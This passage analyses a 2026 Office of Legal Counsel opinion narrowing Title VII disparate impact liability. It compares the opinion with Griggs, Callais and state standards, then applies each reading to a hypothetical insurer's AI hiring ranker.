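The Office of Legal Counsel cites Kennedy's opinion for the rule that a practice need only be a "reasonable" way to achieve a "valid" interest. But Kennedy used "reasonable" when quoting *Griggs*, where the Court had asked for a reasonable measure of job performance. In the same sentence, he required a housing developer that wants to keep a policy to prove it "is necessary to achieve a valid interest". He also thought disparate impact claims help counteract unconscious prejudice, which a search for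 deliberate discrimination would often miss.

*Inclusive Communities* gives employers good support on causation, because it protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create, but much less support for the idea that almost any reason is enough to justify a disparity.

### Louisiana v. Callais

The office's best authority is *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court decided in April 2026. The case concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982 to forbid voting rules with discriminatory results. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-black congressional district after a federal judge found that its earlier map, which had only one, probably violated section 2.

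The Court held, as quoted by the Office of Legal Counsel, that section 2 creates liability only when the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Challengers must offer another map that achieves all the state's legitimate objectives "just as well" and rule out competing explanations for the original. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, compared the new burden to requiring evidence of racially discriminatory intent.

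Congress may not have settled the matter for Title VII in 1991. It had also written a results test into the voting law, and courts had applied that law broadly for decades, but the Court still narrowed it. If a majority shares Scalia's view of disparate impact, the Court could narrow subsection (k) too.

But the two laws differ. A state that draws a district to have a black majority is sorting voters by race, while an employer that stops requiring diplomas is not. Under Section 2, courts must also consider the "totality of circumstances", which leaves them a lot of room, whereas subsection (k) specifies what the employer and the applicant must each demonstrate. The office does not mention this difference when it states the problem it wants to solve. It quotes a sentence from a June 2026 order in *Allen v. Milligan*, another voting case, and inserts "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" in brackets.

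### The three corrections

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the office whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. The office answered that they were not. It relied on constitutional avoidance, the practice of reading a statute to avoid a constitutional problem if the words fairly allow it, and did not conclude that subsection (k) itself was void. It listed three "corrections" and considered all of them essential.

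The first reading makes business necessity easy to prove, because a practice only has to be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job related, and would hold an employer liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job. To support this reading of "necessity", it cited *M'Culloch v. Maryland*, an 1819 decision about the powers of Congress, in which the Supreme Court explained that "necessary" often means no more than convenient or useful.

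The second correction requires an applicant to allege facts showing that a particular practice caused the disparity. If she doesn't, a judge should dismiss her case at the start. She must later prove that the practice caused the disparity, rather than "external factors" or something else the employer did.

Third, the applicant must prove that an alternative practice has less disparate impact and is equally effective, including in its cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

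All three follow from the idea that disparate impact law exists to find hidden intent. If a practice produces unequal results and has no business use, the employer may well have chosen it for those results, whereas a useful practice has an innocent explanation. If an employer turns down a substitute that works just as well, costs no more and excludes fewer people, its refusal starts to suggest that it wants the exclusion.

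The reasoning is coherent, but it cannot explain the outcome in *Griggs*. The office would now presume that Duke Power's diploma rule and aptitude tests were job related, and hoping to improve its workforce was surely a rational purpose. Duke Power would therefore have passed the office's test, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company without dissent.

The office answers that there was "at least a serious risk" of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, given its segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. It even finds intent in the Court's reference to Aesop's fable, in which someone offers milk to a stork and a fox in a vessel that only one can use. But the Supreme Court did not rest its decision on that risk. It accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose and held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful.

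### Furnco's test in an impact case

The Office of Legal Counsel took its definition of an adequate justification from *Furnco*, the case about bricklayers at a blast furnace. Under *Furnco*, an employer could answer a charge of intentional discrimination with a reason "reasonably related to the achievement of some legitimate goal". The office acknowledged that this was a defence to disparate treatment, but it called the defence to disparate impact analogous and applied the same phrase to it.

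This would make business necessity nearly the same as the legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason in *McDonnell Douglas*. At the second step, the employer would give a sensible purpose for its practice. At the third, the applicant would try to show that the purpose was a pretext by pointing to an equally good alternative. Unlike in *McDonnell Douglas*, she would begin with figures about a group instead of her own qualifications, and she would not have to identify a biased manager. But she would still be trying to show that the employer probably discriminated on purpose.

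If a court presumed that an aptitude test was job related, the employer could be better off in one respect than under *McDonnell Douglas*. Under *Burdine*, an employer that offers no evidence of its reason loses if the prima facie case is believed. With the presumption, the employer might not need to produce any evidence until the applicant had shown that the test was irrational. The office may not have intended this, since it also says that employers must "demonstrate" a rational purpose, but a party normally doesn't have to prove what a court presumes in its favor.

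If a rational business purpose were enough, a disparate impact claim would also offer an applicant little beyond what a disparate treatment claim already does. Courts have long accepted statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, particularly when an employer routinely treats a whole group worse.

### The reply from former agency leaders

On 1 July 2026 the EEO Leaders, a group of former EEOC officials and practitioners that includes former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarizes their main arguments.

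They first argue that the original text of Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination. Since 1964 it has also forbidden employers to classify workers in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the provision ends with the words "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", which the office can read as a reference to motive. *Griggs* gave the provision its broader meaning. The 1991 amendments are better evidence because they define a disparate impact violation without mentioning motive.

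The former officials also object that the office relied heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined, and offered no evidence that disparate impact law leads employers to hire by race. The objection about evidence is only partly fair, because New Haven threw out its exam results based on race and cited disparate impact liability to justify it. The EEOC's own affirmative action guidelines, which it rescinded this summer, had also encouraged employers to consider race-conscious measures when their practices produced disparities. But New Haven lost, and Title VII expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. An employer that hires to a quota to avoid disparate impact liability therefore takes on another legal risk. Neither side has shown how many employers do this.

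Their practical objection is that the opinion would leave employers free to use AI hiring tools that nobody has properly validated. They call disparate impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told reporters that the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance", according to CBS News. But employers can already defend a test by proving that it predicts performance, so the opinion mostly helps those that lack such proof.

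### What the words of the statute allow

An employer that must "demonstrate" business necessity has the burden of persuasion, as the office concedes. A presumption that common tests are job related is hard to reconcile with that burden. If the evidence on an aptitude test is evenly balanced, the employer loses under the statute but would win under the presumption.

The employer must also demonstrate that its practice is "job related for the position in question". A court must know what the position is before it can tell whether SAT scores are related to it. A high score might matter for an actuary but not for a forklift driver. A general presumption that SAT scores are job related would make the words "for the position in question" redundant.

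The office has a stronger argument about the word "necessity." Lawyers sometimes use "necessary" to mean useful, the statute requires a practice only to be "consistent with" business necessity, and *Beazer* accepted a rule that went further than safety required. These are good reasons to reject a standard that only indispensable practices could meet, but they don't reduce the standard to convenience. Congress took the term "business necessity" from employment cases, so *Griggs* and *Albemarle* are better guides to its meaning than an 1819 case about a national bank.

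The history of *Wards Cove* is the most serious difficulty for the office. Congress rejected that decision as too favorable to employers, yet even it required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way". A test that asks only whether a practice is rational, convenient or helpful is more lenient. The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), criticizes the office for using *Wards Cove* as a source for its limits even though Congress had rejected the decision's holding on the employer's burden.

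The office can correctly reply that Congress explicitly restored only the burden of persuasion and never defined the standard the employer must meet. That omission leaves room to argue for a strict or a moderate standard, but very little room to argue for one weaker than the one in *Wards Cove*.

Constitutional avoidance does not reconcile the office's three corrections with the statute either, because it only lets a court choose between readings that the text fairly allows. If the Supreme Court thought the Constitution required those corrections and the statute ruled them out, it would have to strike down part of subsection (k) rather than reinterpret it. *Callais* suggests that the present Court might prefer to reinterpret it. The office's opinion is therefore more useful for predicting what the justices might do than for understanding what Congress enacted.

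### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion guides the executive branch and does not bind courts, but lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Agencies customarily treat the office's opinions as controlling, so the broader description probably better predicts how they will act.

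Courts, however, do not have to follow the office's opinion. The National Women's Law Center points to *Rise Economy v. Vought*, in which a federal judge in California rejected the office's interpretation of a different statute, on funding for a consumer protection agency, in March 2026. The office itself cites *Loper Bright* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that an agency's reading of a statute is not permissible unless it is the best one. Judges decide which reading is best, and this applies to both the office's opinion and the EEOC's guidelines.

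An employer probably cannot escape liability by saying it relied on the opinion. Title VII protects employers that relied in good faith on a written interpretation "of the Commission", meaning the EEOC, but the Justice Department wrote this opinion. The EEOC could try to create that protection by issuing its own formal interpretation.

The opinion's argument does not cover age claims, such as those against Workday. The office noted that disparate impact liability for age does not raise the same problems because age, unlike race, does not trigger the strictest constitutional review. Even so, employers already have an easier defence to age claims.

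Subsection (k) has not changed since June, and trial judges must still follow their own circuit's precedents, which means *Lanning* in Philadelphia and *Craig* in Los Angeles. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the office's arguments in future lawsuits. Those arguments would have the best chance in a circuit with little precedent on the standard, or in the Supreme Court.

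### The executive order and the Uniform Guidelines

The opinion carries out President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which directs the government to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can tell federal agencies which cases to pursue but cannot repeal a statute. National Law Review reports that the EEOC had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims before the opinion appeared. Applicants who would have relied on the agency now need their own lawyers, experts and data.

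The EEOC has also been withdrawing its guidance. Colvin (2026) reported in October that the agency had voted to drop its 2012 advice on applicants with criminal histories (*EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The office had specifically called similar advice on background checks inconsistent with its presumption.

The office's largest target is the Uniform Guidelines, which it objected impose 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It drew on the work of Gail Heriot, a law professor and member of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, who thinks typical employers find the requirements incomprehensible. Her complaint is fair, at least for small employers. In *Disparate Impact and the Soft Coercion of the Uniform Guidelines*, Heriot also finds it remarkable that the Supreme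 Court has taken so long to confront Scalia's question.

In October 2026 the EEOC sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the agency as close to withdrawing them. The agency had aimed for a final rule in November, but there was no sign of one by early December.

Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would change less than either side suggests. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that, according to the EEOC's summary, the action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, which the Justice and Labor departments helped to adopt in 1978. The article also calls it an open question whether courts would keep using the guidelines' principles. They probably would, at least in part, because the Supreme Court had already required proof by professionally acceptable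 methods in *Albemarle*, three years before the guidelines existed, and the EEOC cannot rescind that decision.

The guidelines also help employers, who can follow them and point to a method that federal agencies have approved. Without the guidelines, an employer would have to persuade a judge that its expert chose a sound method, and the applicant's expert could argue for a stricter one.

### How states word the justification

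An employer must also satisfy state law, which a federal opinion on Title VII does not change. California's employment regulations require an employer to prove "an overriding legitimate business purpose" and to show that the practice is "necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business". Convenience would not meet that standard. Its wording comes from *Lorillard*, the 1971 tobacco company case. Since October 2025, California's rules on automated hiring systems have also made an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to claims and defences.

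New Jersey adopted its own disparate impact rules in December 2025. Under these rules, an employer must prove that it has a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" and that its practice is necessary to achieve that interest. *McDonnell Douglas* also uses the words "legitimate" and "nondiscriminatory", but it only requires the employer to state a reason.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on a protected trait. The provision does not mention business necessity. Employers will argue that "discrimination" already excludes practices they can justify, and applicants will argue that the legislature would have included a defence if it had wanted one.

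| Source of the standard | What the employer has to show |
|---|---|
| Title VII | The practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity |
| Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII | The practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
| California's regulations | An overriding purpose, and a practice necessary to safe and efficient operation |
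| New Jersey's rules | A practice necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest |
| Illinois's AI provision | No justification stated |

Connecticut's rule that AI is no defence to a discrimination claim stops an employer from blaming the software for a decision. An employer that proves its ranker selects good letter writers is making a different argument, because it is defending the test itself, whether a person or a program marks it.

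In practice, the strictest of these standards matters most for a company that hires in several states, because using one well-supported tool everywhere is usually simpler than using a different tool in each state.

### The insurer's ranker under each reading

Suppose the hypothetical insurer defends its ranking tool before two judges. One applies *Lanning*'s strict standard, and the other adopts the office's lenient one. The applicant has the same evidence in both cases.

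The readings already differ on causation. The insurer tells both judges that group B scored lower because many of its members learned English later in life, and that the ranker only recorded the difference. The strict judge rejects this, because Duke Power could not blame segregated schools for its test results. The lenient judge might accept it and treat the applicants' schooling as an external factor, in which case the insurer wins without having to justify the ranker.

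If the case continues, the strict judge wants evidence that the score measures something correspondents need and that people below the cut-off are unlikely to do the job well. The insurer probably loses because its weak correlation does not justify its cut-off. The lenient judge needs only the hiring manager's testimony that correspondents write letters for most of the day and that the company wants good writers, so the insurer wins without needing its study.

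| | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker for claims correspondents | Probably fails, because nothing supports the cut-off | Passes on the manager's testimony |
| Ranker for warehouse pickers | Fails | Probably passes, because careful writers may be careful pickers |
| Evidence on job-relatedness evenly balanced | Employer loses | Employer wins if the judge presumes job-relatedness |
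| Clarity score as an alternative | Matters only if the insurer first justifies the ranker | Fails if its effectiveness is debatable |

The clarity score shows how much the third correction would add. Its correlation with performance was almost the same as the ranker's, but the study was too small to prove that the two scores work equally well. The applicant could still win on those correlations under the ordinary burden of persuasion, but under the office's rule she could lose just because an honest expert admits to being uncertain.

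Under the lenient reading, an employer would have to prove little. The warehouse could probably justify its hiring tool with a plausible guess that careful writers are careful pickers, even though pickers write almost nothing.

The strict reading also has drawbacks. A small insurer with 50 correspondents could choose a sensible writing test, study it honestly and still lack enough data to defend its cut-off. It might then drop the test and rely on interviews, which applicants can also challenge but which leave less evidence. The insurer would fare better under *Albemarle*'s standard than under *Lanning*'s, because it could justify an exercise based on real claims letters by its content, without showing that scores correlate with job performance.

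The lenient reading also discourages employers from testing whether their tools work. Suppose one insurer studies 1,000 correspondents and finds a correlation of 0.01 between scores and performance, which makes a true correlation above about 0.07 unlikely. Another insurer buys the same ranker and never checks it. If the first insurer keeps using the ranker, it will struggle to defend that choice as rational, while the second can testify that good writing seemed useful, and the lenient judge will accept that. Under the strict reading both insurers lose, so the second has a reason to run the study before it rejects anyone.
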